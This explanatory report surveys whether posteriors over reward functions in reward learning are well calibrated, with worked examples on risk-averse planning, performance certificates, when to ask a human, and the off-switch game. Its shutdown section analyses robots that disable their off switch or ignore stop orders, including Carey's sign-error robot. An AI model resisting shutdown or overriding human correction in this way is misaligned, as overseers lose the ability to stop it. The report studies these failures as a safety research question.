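# Are posteriors over reward functions calibrated enough to base safety decisions on?

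## What is a posterior over reward functions, and when is it calibrated?

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements, rather than from an objective that a programmer writes by hand. It learns a reward function, which is a rule that scores each state and action, or each prompt and response, by how good it is. Human data rarely determine a single reward function, so some methods keep a probability distribution over many candidates. They start with a prior distribution and update it on the data to get the posterior over reward functions.

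Much of the interest in this posterior comes from AI safety. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that a beneficial AI should aim only to realise human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them mainly from human behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents Bayesian inference over rewards as one way to put those principles into practice. Such a system can act cautiously, ask a question or accept shutdown when its uncertainty is high. But it will do so at the right moments only if its uncertainty is about the right size, because a system that is 99% sure of a wrong reward function has no reason to ask anything.

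### From behaviour to rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of decisions that follow one another in time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on:

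$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Walking out into the rain has a low immediate reward but can have a high Q-value if it leads to something good.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it, infers an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by describing the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set is always large, and it includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that function.

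Early IRL algorithms dealt with this by adding a rule for picking one reward function from the set. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued for keeping the uncertainty instead. They give a four-state problem in which the expert's preferred action in state 1 leads back to state 1 with probability 0.4, and to states 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any one of these three states would explain why the expert prefers that action.

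Their posterior has three ingredients. The prior $P(R)$ states how plausible each reward function is before any data arrive. The likelihood states how probable the observed actions would be if a given reward function were the true one, and for this they assume that the expert is Boltzmann-rational, which means that better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

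The rationality coefficient $\beta$ (Ramachandran and Amir write it $\alpha$) sets how reliable the expert is. With $\beta$ near zero the expert chooses almost at random, and with a very large $\beta$ the expert almost never errs. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert is trying to collect reward rather than exploring, and that the expert's policy does not change over time. This lets them multiply the probabilities of the separate actions together. For a data set $D$ of observed state–action pairs, Bayes' theorem then gives

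$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(R)\,\prod_{(s,a)\in D} P(a \mid s, R)}{P(D)}$$

The last component is the inference algorithm. The denominator $P(D)$ is a sum over every possible reward function, and no one can calculate it exactly except in a few special cases. Practical methods either draw samples from the posterior or fit a simpler distribution to it. The likelihood also needs Q-values, so the original algorithm for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward function it considers, perhaps thousands of times in one run. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) set out to remove this extra computation in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

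### A worked example

Suppose a robot watches someone walk from a gate to a front door. The direct path crosses a lawn and takes one minute, while the path around the lawn takes two. The robot considers two reward functions. "Speed only" subtracts 1 point per minute. "Lawn matters" does the same and subtracts 2 more points for stepping on the grass. Each walk is a single decision, so the Q-value of a path is its reward. The robot assumes $\beta = 1$ and gives each candidate a prior probability of one half. It then sees the person walk around the lawn twice and across it once.

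| Candidate | Reward, across | Reward, around | P(around) | Likelihood of the three walks | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | −1 | −2 | 0.269 | 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.053 | 0.27 |
| Lawn matters | −3 | −2 | 0.731 | 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.144 | 0.73 |

The last column is each likelihood divided by the sum of the two, because the equal priors cancel. So the robot's posterior probability that the lawn matters is 73%.

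That figure depends heavily on the robot's assumptions. If the robot had assumed a more reliable walker, with $\beta = 3$, the same three walks would have made it 95% confident. If it had kept $\beta = 1$ but started with a prior of only 10% on "lawn matters", the same walks would have made it only 23% confident.

How much this matters depends on how the robot uses the number. Ramachandran and Amir proved that an agent that only has to do well on average can replace the posterior with its mean and follow whatever policy is optimal for that mean reward function. Here the mean reward is −2.46 for crossing and −2 for going around, so the robot goes around, as it would at any confidence above one half. Confidences of 73% and 95% therefore lead to the same choice, but they would lead to different choices if the robot had a rule such as "ask the owner unless you are at least 90% sure".

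### Comparisons, reward models and ensembles

With language models the evidence usually takes a different form. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard statistical model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces through latent strengths: each item has a hidden positive strength, and it wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths combined. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score $r$, the probability that a judge prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$ becomes

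$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with two options and $\beta$ set to 1. If one option scores a point higher than the other, it has a 73% chance of winning, as in the lawn example.

A reward model is a neural network that computes $r(x,y)$. Developers train it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, averaged over the data, where $y^+$ is the response the human preferred and $y^-$ is the one the human rejected. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model trained this way gives one score per response but doesn't indicate how strongly the data support it.

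The most common remedy is a reward-model ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, describes the basic method, which is to train several reward models for the same task from different random seeds, sometimes on resampled versions of the data, and use the standard deviation of their scores as the uncertainty. To save computation, many researchers train only small output networks, or "heads", on top of a single pretrained language model. If we treat the ensemble's members as a few samples from the posterior over rewards, how much they disagree indicates how uncertain the reward remains given the data.

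That reading is only a fairly loose approximation. A reward function should appear among posterior samples in proportion to how well it fits both the prior and the data. An ensemble member is the end point of an optimisation run, and members differ because of random starting weights or resampled data, which have no fixed relation to any prior anyone would write down. For example, if each head is linear and the training loss, including a penalty on large weights, has a single minimum, every run on the same data reaches that minimum. The ensemble then shows zero uncertainty, however few comparisons it was trained on. A Bayesian treatment of the same linear head, which *RewardUQ* also tests, gives a spread that starts wide and narrows as comparisons accumulate. To keep its ensemble members from converging, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that holds each one near its own random starting point. This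 preserves disagreement, but the width of the spread then depends on the chosen strength of the penalty. When heads share one frozen language model, their spread also leaves out any uncertainty about the features that model supplies.

### What unlimited data cannot settle

Different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour, so a posterior over them generally does not shrink to a single function as data accumulate. Researchers call this partial identifiability.

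Three changes to a reward function account for most of the ambiguity that matters here. The simplest is a constant: add 10 points to both paths in the lawn example and every choice probability stays where it was. Positive scaling is another: an agent that always acts optimally behaves identically if all its rewards double. The least obvious is potential shaping, which takes any function $\Phi$ of the state and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

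$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping gives the agent a bonus for arriving in a state, which it loses on leaving. In the discounted sum over a whole path, the extra terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent's choices can't affect this term. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping and positive linear transformations preserve the optimal policy, and that any other transformation may alter it unless one assumes more about the environment.

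Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a special case of potential shaping in a task that never ends, so it doesn't change which behavior is best, but it can in a task that ends. If the walker received an extra 10 points per minute, "speed only" would give 9 points for crossing and 18 for going around, so a walker who cared only about the score would always go around.

If the rewards of a Boltzmann-rational person, who sometimes makes mistakes, were doubled, they would choose the better option more often, so their error rate carries information about scale. But the formula contains only the product of $\beta$ and the Q-value, so larger rewards with a less reliable chooser can give identical predictions, and the data can fix the scale only if $\beta$ is already known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and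 colleagues, 2022) works out the exact ambiguity for a range of data sources. One counterintuitive result is that a judge who errs in the Boltzmann way reveals more about the reward function than a judge who never errs. Close calls produce more mistakes, so the noisy judge's error rate lets us estimate how far apart two options are, while the perfect judge's choices reveal only their order. This advantage depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

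In the language-model setting, people compare responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to that prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. Each member of an ensemble can therefore have its own arbitrary offset, and the standard deviation of the raw scores partly measures these offsets rather than disagreement about what people prefer. *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training loss that pulls the scores towards zero, and notes that practitioners often miss this step. More generally, a credible interval (a range to which the posterior gives a stated probability, such as 90%) for a raw reward value means little until one has fixed a zero point and a scale.

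The leftover ambiguity is harmless if all the surviving reward functions recommend the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this holds for truly Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, provided the system uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. The guarantee disappears if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. For example, a door might lead to either of two rooms with equal probability. Its expected value is the same whether the rooms' rewards are 0 and 0 or +100 and −100, so watching people use the door cannot distinguish the two reward functions. If a similar door in another building leads to the first room nine times in ten, the first reward function values that door at 0 and the second at 80.

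### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the human choices themselves, and it stays however much data one collects. The lawn example contains both. After three walks the robot does not know which reward function is right, which is epistemic. Even if it knew, it could not be sure which way the walker would go next, which is aleatoric. If $Y$ is 1 when the next walk goes around and 0 when it goes across, the variance of the prediction splits accordingly:

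$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_R\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R]\big) + \mathbb{E}_R\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid R]\big)$$

Overall, the robot predicts a 61% chance that the walker will go around, with a variance of 0.239. Of this variance, 0.042 is epistemic and 0.197 is aleatoric. Most of the robot's uncertainty about the next walk would therefore remain even with perfect knowledge of the walker's reward function.

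The distinction matters because a reward model can predict a preference of 50% either when human judges are evenly split over two responses or when its training data contained nothing like them. More labels help when the data is missing but do little when the judges are split. The Bradley–Terry model treats the human's choice as random and the reward function as fixed, so any uncertainty about a reward value is epistemic. Some researchers instead assume that the reward itself is noisy, so the variance their models output means something different from the spread of an ensemble.

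Partial identifiability doesn't fit this scheme neatly. It is epistemic because it is a lack of knowledge, but more data of the same kind will never remove it. Data from several environments can reduce it.

### Calibration and coverage

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. For ranges, calibration is measured by coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. About nine in ten 90% credible intervals should contain the true value.

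Calibration has to describe a method over many cases, because a single person's reward function is not a repeated event. The robot's 73% is calibrated if roughly 73% of all the walkers for whom it would report that number do care about the lawn. The exact Bayesian posterior is calibrated on average if true reward functions occur with the frequencies in the prior and people choose as the likelihood assumes. Either condition can fail, and the computed posterior may be only an approximation.

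Whether the computed distribution matches the true Bayesian posterior depends on the algorithm. A sampler can get stuck in one region, and an approximation can be too narrow. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues point out that one earlier fast method tied its rewards to a single estimate of the Q-values, so its variance was much lower than the true posterior's. In problems small enough for a slower, more exact method, one can check for such errors without knowing anything about real people.

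Even a perfectly calculated posterior can fail to match reality. Suppose the robot keeps watching until it has seen 300 walks, 180 around the lawn and 120 across. The odds in favour of "lawn matters" are now about $10^{26}$ to 1. But "lawn matters" predicts around 219 detours, and 180 is five standard deviations below that. Neither candidate describes this walker. Perhaps the walker doesn't care about the lawn and only avoids it when the grass is wet. The robot's arithmetic is correct, but its near-certainty is worthless because Bayes' theorem only compares the candidates it is given. This is misspecification, which means that no setting of the assumed model matches how the data arose. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever build a model of human behaviour that is entirely free of it.

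A posterior can be calibrated but too uninformative to be useful. If half of all walkers care about the lawn, a robot that ignores every observation and always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated. *RewardUQ* found a milder version of this problem when it examined the calibration of reward models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Both models predicted human preferences with an average gap of less than 0.1 between stated probability and observed frequency, but the smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%. A system that used the smaller model and asked a human whenever it was unsure would ask very often.

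## Which safety decisions would rest on the posterior, and what does each need from it?

A posterior over rewards can be accurate enough for one decision and badly wrong for another. Suppose a robot is considering an action worth an unknown amount $U$ to its owner, while doing nothing is worth 0. The robot's posterior for $U$ is a normal distribution with mean 1. The robot gives the action a 16% chance of being harmful if the standard deviation is 1, but only about a 0.04% chance if it is 0.3.

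A robot that only maximises expected reward will act in both cases, because it uses only the posterior mean. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method that infers a posterior from several reward functions, each written for a different environment, and then plans with the mean. Such a system doesn't need an accurate mean, as long as the mean ranks the options correctly. Safety decisions require more of the posterior because they use its spread.

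### Planning for bad cases

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a designer who writes a reward function with only some environments in mind. Their robot has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer never thinks of lava, so the written reward function leaves it out, and the robot later meets lava in use. They therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. If a reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$, the posterior is

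$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde w$ stands for the written weights and $\tilde M$ for the training environment. The vector $\tilde\phi$ contains the average feature totals a robot would collect there by following the written reward. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how good the designer is at writing rewards, and $Z(w)$ accounts for the other reward functions the designer could have written. If the training map has no lava, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever the designer writes, so the written reward gives no evidence about the lava weight. If the prior also treats the weights as independent, the robot remains as uncertain about the lava weight as it was under the prior.

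The robot then draws sample weights $w_i$ from the posterior and picks the path $\xi$ whose worst score is highest:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\, \min_i\, w_i^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test map, and counted the runs in which the robot touched it. Their robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava feature and received only 50 raw sensor values per cell, although it did worse when the written reward relied on a terrain classifier. But a robot that was too cautious about everything unfamiliar would also have scored well, so the test doesn't show that the posterior had the right width. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

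Planning for the worst sample has another drawback, which is that the result depends on how many samples one draws. For a normal distribution, the lowest of 10 samples lies on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 1,000 lies 3.2 below. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a stated worst fraction of cases, avoids this. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises a mixture of the mean and the CVaR of its return $\rho(\pi,R)$:

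$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\rho(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\rho(\pi,R)], \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{t}\Big(t - \tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,t-X)\big]\Big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, CVaR is the average over the worst 5%. The second formula also works for a finite set of posterior samples, and it turns the problem into a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. A related idea in language-model training is to penalise responses on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees.

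One of their examples is a factory machine that ages through four stages. At each stage the owner can replace parts at a fairly predictable cost, or do nothing, which is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set $\alpha = 0.99$. The policy that was best on average never replaced anything. The policy that maximised CVaR sometimes replaced parts in the middle stages and always did in the last. Both policies came from the same distribution, but the cautious one depended on only the worst 20 samples. Its caution is misplaced if those 20 are wrong, even if the other 1,980 are accurate.

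Their other example uses a real posterior. The robot sees one demonstration that stays on white cells and avoids red ones, and has to plan from places the demonstrator never visited. To avoid committing to one true reward function, they scored each policy on the same posterior samples they had used to compute it. This shows that the optimisation works, but not whether the tail of the posterior was right. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety, because it protects only against the uncertainty the robot has represented.

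Both methods also need a baseline, because adding a constant to one sampled reward function can change which sample counts as the worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several baselines and got the best results by comparing each path with the behaviour expected in training. In the red-and-white example, a fully cautious robot took a short cut through a red cell when it measured plain return, but avoided red when it measured return relative to the demonstrator. So even with a well-calibrated posterior, what counts as "the worst 5%" depends on the baseline the designer chooses.

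### Certifying a policy

Before leaving a robot unsupervised, its owner may want a bound on how much worse its policy is than the best one. Under a reward function $R$, the policy loss is the difference between the best achievable value and the policy's value:

$$L(R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R$$

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate this loss for every reward function that their sampler draws from the posterior, and report a high quantile called the value at risk:

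$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf\{z : P(L \le z \mid D) \ge \alpha\}$$

If the 0.95 value at risk is 0.5, the posterior gives a 95% probability that the loss is at most 0.5. Doubling every reward would double the loss, so the scale is fixed by making the absolute values of the feature weights sum to 1.

They also add a margin because the number of samples is finite. With their settings, the sampler keeps about 495 reward functions, so the 0.95 bound is the 478th smallest loss and the 0.99 bound is the 494th, the second largest. The margin accounts for sampling error, but not for errors in the posterior itself.

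In their main test, they generated 200 random 9×9 grid worlds, each with a randomly drawn reward function, and gave the robot perfect demonstrations. They checked how often the true loss was below the bound. In one comparison, the 0.95 bound held 98% of the time and the 0.99 bound held every time. The 0.95 bound was also small enough to be useful, averaging 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An earlier bound that doesn't use the posterior was 143 after one demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

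This does test coverage, but under easy conditions, because the true rewards came from the same range as the uniform prior and the assumed demonstrator was almost as reliable as the real one. When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator act at random 20% of the time, the bounds still held in most worlds if they set the rationality coefficient $\beta$ (which they write $c$) between 1 and 10. At $\beta = 50$ the bound often fell below the true loss. Earlier work with expert demonstrations had commonly used values from 25 to 500, so this mistake is plausible. Coverage also depended on the policy. When they deliberately added errors to a policy and gave the robot only one demonstration, every bound except the cautious 0.99 one held less often.

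The same numbers can be less accurate if the owner only wants to choose between policies. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum gave the robot one demonstration of safe driving and compared three policies: one that drove safely, one that ignored other cars and one that tried to hit them. The bounds on their losses were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which ranked the policies correctly. If all three bounds had been half as large, the owner would still have chosen the first policy. But an owner who required a loss below 0.5 would have wrongly approved that policy, because its bound would have been 0.43 instead of 0.85.

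Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make such a certificate the goal of learning. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and here it means

$$P\big(L(R) \le \varepsilon \mid D\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

This means the value at risk at level $1-\delta$ must be at most $\varepsilon$. They prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations a robot needs to meet this condition if it chooses its questions well. The limit is extremely loose, at about 1.5 trillion demonstrations for 100 states, four actions, $\beta = 4$, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$. In their 10×10 grid worlds, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the condition by the 50th question, and its true loss had fallen to zero.

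However, the probability in this guarantee is computed from the posterior, so a robot that is certain of the wrong reward function will satisfy the condition immediately. The experiments favored an accurate posterior because the rewards came from the robot's prior and the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with a $\beta$ the robot knew.

### Asking a person

A robot that can ask questions has to decide what to ask and when to stop, and these need different things from the posterior. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the value at risk for both. The robot calculates the value at risk of its policy loss separately for each starting state $s$, asks the human what to do in the state where it is highest, and updates its posterior. It stops when

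$$\max_s \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big(L(s)\big) < \varepsilon$$

If the robot underestimates every loss by the same factor, it still asks about the right state, because that only requires ranking the risks correctly. But it stops asking too early, because deciding when to stop requires knowing how large the losses are. In 8×8 grid worlds, asking about the state with the highest estimated risk reduced policy loss faster than asking random questions or following an older rule that asks where the robot is least sure how the expert would act.

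Uncertainty about the expert's next action is a poor guide to what a robot should ask, because it mixes uncertainty about the rewards with randomness in the expert's choices. Bajgar and colleagues show this with a "jail", a state that the robot can never leave and where every action has the same result. A Boltzmann-rational expert in jail picks actions at random, so its next action stays as hard to predict as possible no matter how many questions the robot asks. A robot using one published rule kept asking about the jail and learned nothing useful. When the robot instead chose questions by how much it expected to learn about the rewards or about its own errors, it found an optimal policy within 10 questions in all 16 trials.

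Resolving even epistemic uncertainty is useful only if the answer might change the robot's decision. If one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the alternative is worth 1, the first action is better either way, so the robot gains nothing by finding out which value is right.

For the single action introduced at the start, this value has a simple formula. Suppose that the robot can show its plan to a person who knows $U$ and will veto the action if it is harmful. The robot then gets $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the benefit of asking is

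$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0) = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

The right-hand side is for a normal posterior with a positive mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the benefit is $0.242 - 0.159 = 0.083$. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, it is about 0.00003, roughly 2,500 times smaller. If each question takes time worth 0.01 to the person, the robot with $\sigma = 1$ should ask and the robot with $\sigma = 0.3$ should go ahead without asking. At this value of $\mu$, a robot should ask only if $\sigma$ is above about 0.58.

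In this example, a standard deviation that is too small does more harm per decision than one that is too large. If it should be 1 but the robot's is 0.3, the robot skips a question worth 0.083 to save 0.01, and so loses 0.073 on average each time. If it should be 0.3 but the robot's is 1, the robot asks a needless question and wastes 0.01. One skipped question loses as much as about seven needless ones. The needless questions can still add up to more if the robot faces thousands of routine decisions, and a person who has to approve everything may stop reading the requests.

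The evidence for all these methods comes from grid worlds, driving simulators, and a task in which a robot learned to set a table. None of these papers reports a deployed system that bases a safety decision on uncertainty about rewards.

### Accepting shutdown

The veto in this example is also an off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, let a robot choose between acting at once (which includes disabling its off switch), switching itself off, and announcing its plan so that a human can stop it. If $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the human lets an action of value $U$ go ahead, the robot's incentive to leave the choice to the human is

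$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

For a perfectly rational human, $\Delta$ is the benefit of asking from the previous formula. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both $U > 0$ and $U < 0$. In this ideal case the robot hardly needs calibration. Even a benefit of 0.00003 is enough reason to leave the switch alone, because doing so carries no penalty.

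But people make mistakes, and then the size of the uncertainty matters again. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the robot's choice depends on just five numbers. Three come from the posterior: the probability $p$ that the action is good, the average gain $g$ if it is, and the average harm $h$ if it isn't. The other two are the probability $q_+$ that the human allows a good action and the probability $q_-$ that the human stops a harmful one. Deferring is better than acting if

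$$(1-p)\,q_-\,h > p\,(1-q_+)\,g$$

The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit the human blocks by mistake. In the running example, if the human is equally reliable in both cases, a robot with a standard deviation of 1 defers to anyone who is right more than 93% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it defers only to someone who errs less than about once in 30,000 decisions; otherwise, it has a reason to disable the switch. An overconfident robot would therefore override almost any real person.

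Too much uncertainty also makes a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal about what its user wants, and varied how uncertain the robot was after seeing it. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of the correct Bayesian posterior. The loss from excess uncertainty grew faster when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it then had trouble picking a sensible plan to propose. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

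These results assume that the robot's posterior is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when it isn't. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's game, continuing is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In one case out of ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. By that calculation, continuing is worth either 2 or 54, so the robot has no reason to shut down whatever $\theta$ is. When $\theta$ is 1 and the human orders it to stop, it carries on, and the human loses 50.

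In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and $\theta = 1$, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human's expected value is negative whatever they do. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it.

The faulty robot assigns zero probability to $U < 0$ in the off-switch formula, and Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of zero. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same harm as the sign error. Under one proposed safeguard, the robot obeys for a trial period, checks whether its model predicts the human's orders, and defers permanently if it doesn't. Carey replies that a robot whose software confuses two actions could pass this check and still do the wrong thing. If one of those actions were shutting down, the robot might never shut down.

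Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. In the example, hard-coding obedience to the button raises the human's expected result to 0.9, but the benefit disappears if the robot avoids the states in which the button works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down causes other problems, such as robots that switch themselves off when nothing is wrong.

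Calibration alone is also not enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might doubt that it would learn our actual preferences. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, find that a robot with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, since the human may stop it because they lack information that the robot has.

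Other proposals don't rely on reward uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) analyzes when a human with limited time should oversee an agent, without the agent inferring the human's reward function. It also describes work by Nayebi (2025) that ranks objectives in strict order of priority to make an agent correctable without any uncertainty about preferences. If these methods work, a badly calibrated posterior would matter less for shutdown, though it would still affect planning and certification.

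### The same mean, different decisions

The table applies these rules to the running example and to a third posterior, which gives 99% probability to a value of 1.10 and 1% to a value of −8.95. This posterior has the same mean and standard deviation as the first.

| Decision rule | Normal, standard deviation 1 | Normal, standard deviation 0.3 | 1% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if the mean is above 0 | 1: act | 1: act | 1: act |
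| Act if the average of the worst 10% is above 0 | −0.76: don't act | 0.47: act | 0.10: act |
| Certify "always act" if the 0.95 value at risk of its loss is below 0.5 | 0.64: refuse | 0: certify | 0: certify |
| Ask a perfect judge if the benefit exceeds 0.01 | 0.083: ask | 0.00003: don't ask | 0.090: ask |
| Defer to a person who is right 99% of the time if the net benefit is above 0 | 0.072: defer | −0.010: don't defer | 0.078: defer |

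The first and third posteriors have identical means and standard deviations, but the planner and the certificate treat them differently. A 0.95 value at risk is unaffected by a disaster with a 1% probability, which is one reason Brown, Niekum and Petrik prefer CVaR. CVaR over the worst 10% averages the disaster with nine times as many good cases, but over the worst 1% it would be −8.95. The rules for asking and deferring give similar answers for both posteriors because they multiply the probability of harm by its size.

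Some rules also fail with less error than others. Suppose the first column is correct, so the correct standard deviation is 1, and the robot's posterior is normal but too narrow. The certificate goes wrong once the robot's standard deviation falls below 0.91, an error of 9%. The other three cautious decisions stay correct until it falls to about 0.58. These thresholds depend on the costs and cut-offs, but the top row would not change however narrow the posterior became. An experiment that checks only whether the posterior mean leads to a good policy would therefore miss all of these failures.

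## How can calibration be tested when nobody observes the true reward?

Nobody can observe a person's true reward function and compare it with the posterior. Researchers therefore either choose a reward function and simulate a person who has it, or test predictions about something people do reveal, such as which of two summaries they prefer.

### Coverage in simulated worlds

To test coverage, a researcher draws a reward function from the prior, simulates demonstrations using the assumed model of the demonstrator, computes the posterior, and checks whether the 90% credible interval contains the true value. Over many repetitions, about 90% of the intervals should contain their true values. *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter in the guide to the statistics program Stan, points out that an exact posterior passes this test by construction. A clear departure from 90% therefore means that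 the computation is wrong.

Testing a posterior against a single simulated true reward can be misleading. Suppose a reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the robot gets three measurements of it, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The correct posterior has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true value is 0 and the measurements average 1.2, the correct 90% interval runs from 0.08 to 1.72 and excludes the true value. A programmer who accidentally made the prior and noise variances ten times too large would get an interval from −1.70 to 3.50, which contains it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) use a similar example in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* to argue for testing many true values drawn from the prior.

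The choice of true values to test also matters. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior. In the example, the correct 90% interval contains the true reward 94% of the time when that reward is 0, but only 57% of the time when it is 3. A method can therefore pass with an average coverage of exactly 90% and still be badly overconfident about people with unusual preferences.

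Intervals taken straight from the prior also have perfect coverage, but they are uninformative, like the robot's constant answer of 50%. Interval width and the log score both reveal this. The log score is the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the method gave to the true value, averaged over many cases, and higher is better. The table compares three methods on the three-measurement example.

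| Posterior | Width of 90% interval | Coverage | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data (standard deviation 1) | 3.29 | 90% | −1.42 |
| Correct (standard deviation 0.5) | 1.64 | 90% | −0.73 |
| Right mean, half the correct width (0.25) | 0.82 | 59% | −1.53 |

By the log score, the overconfident method is slightly worse than one that ignores the data altogether.

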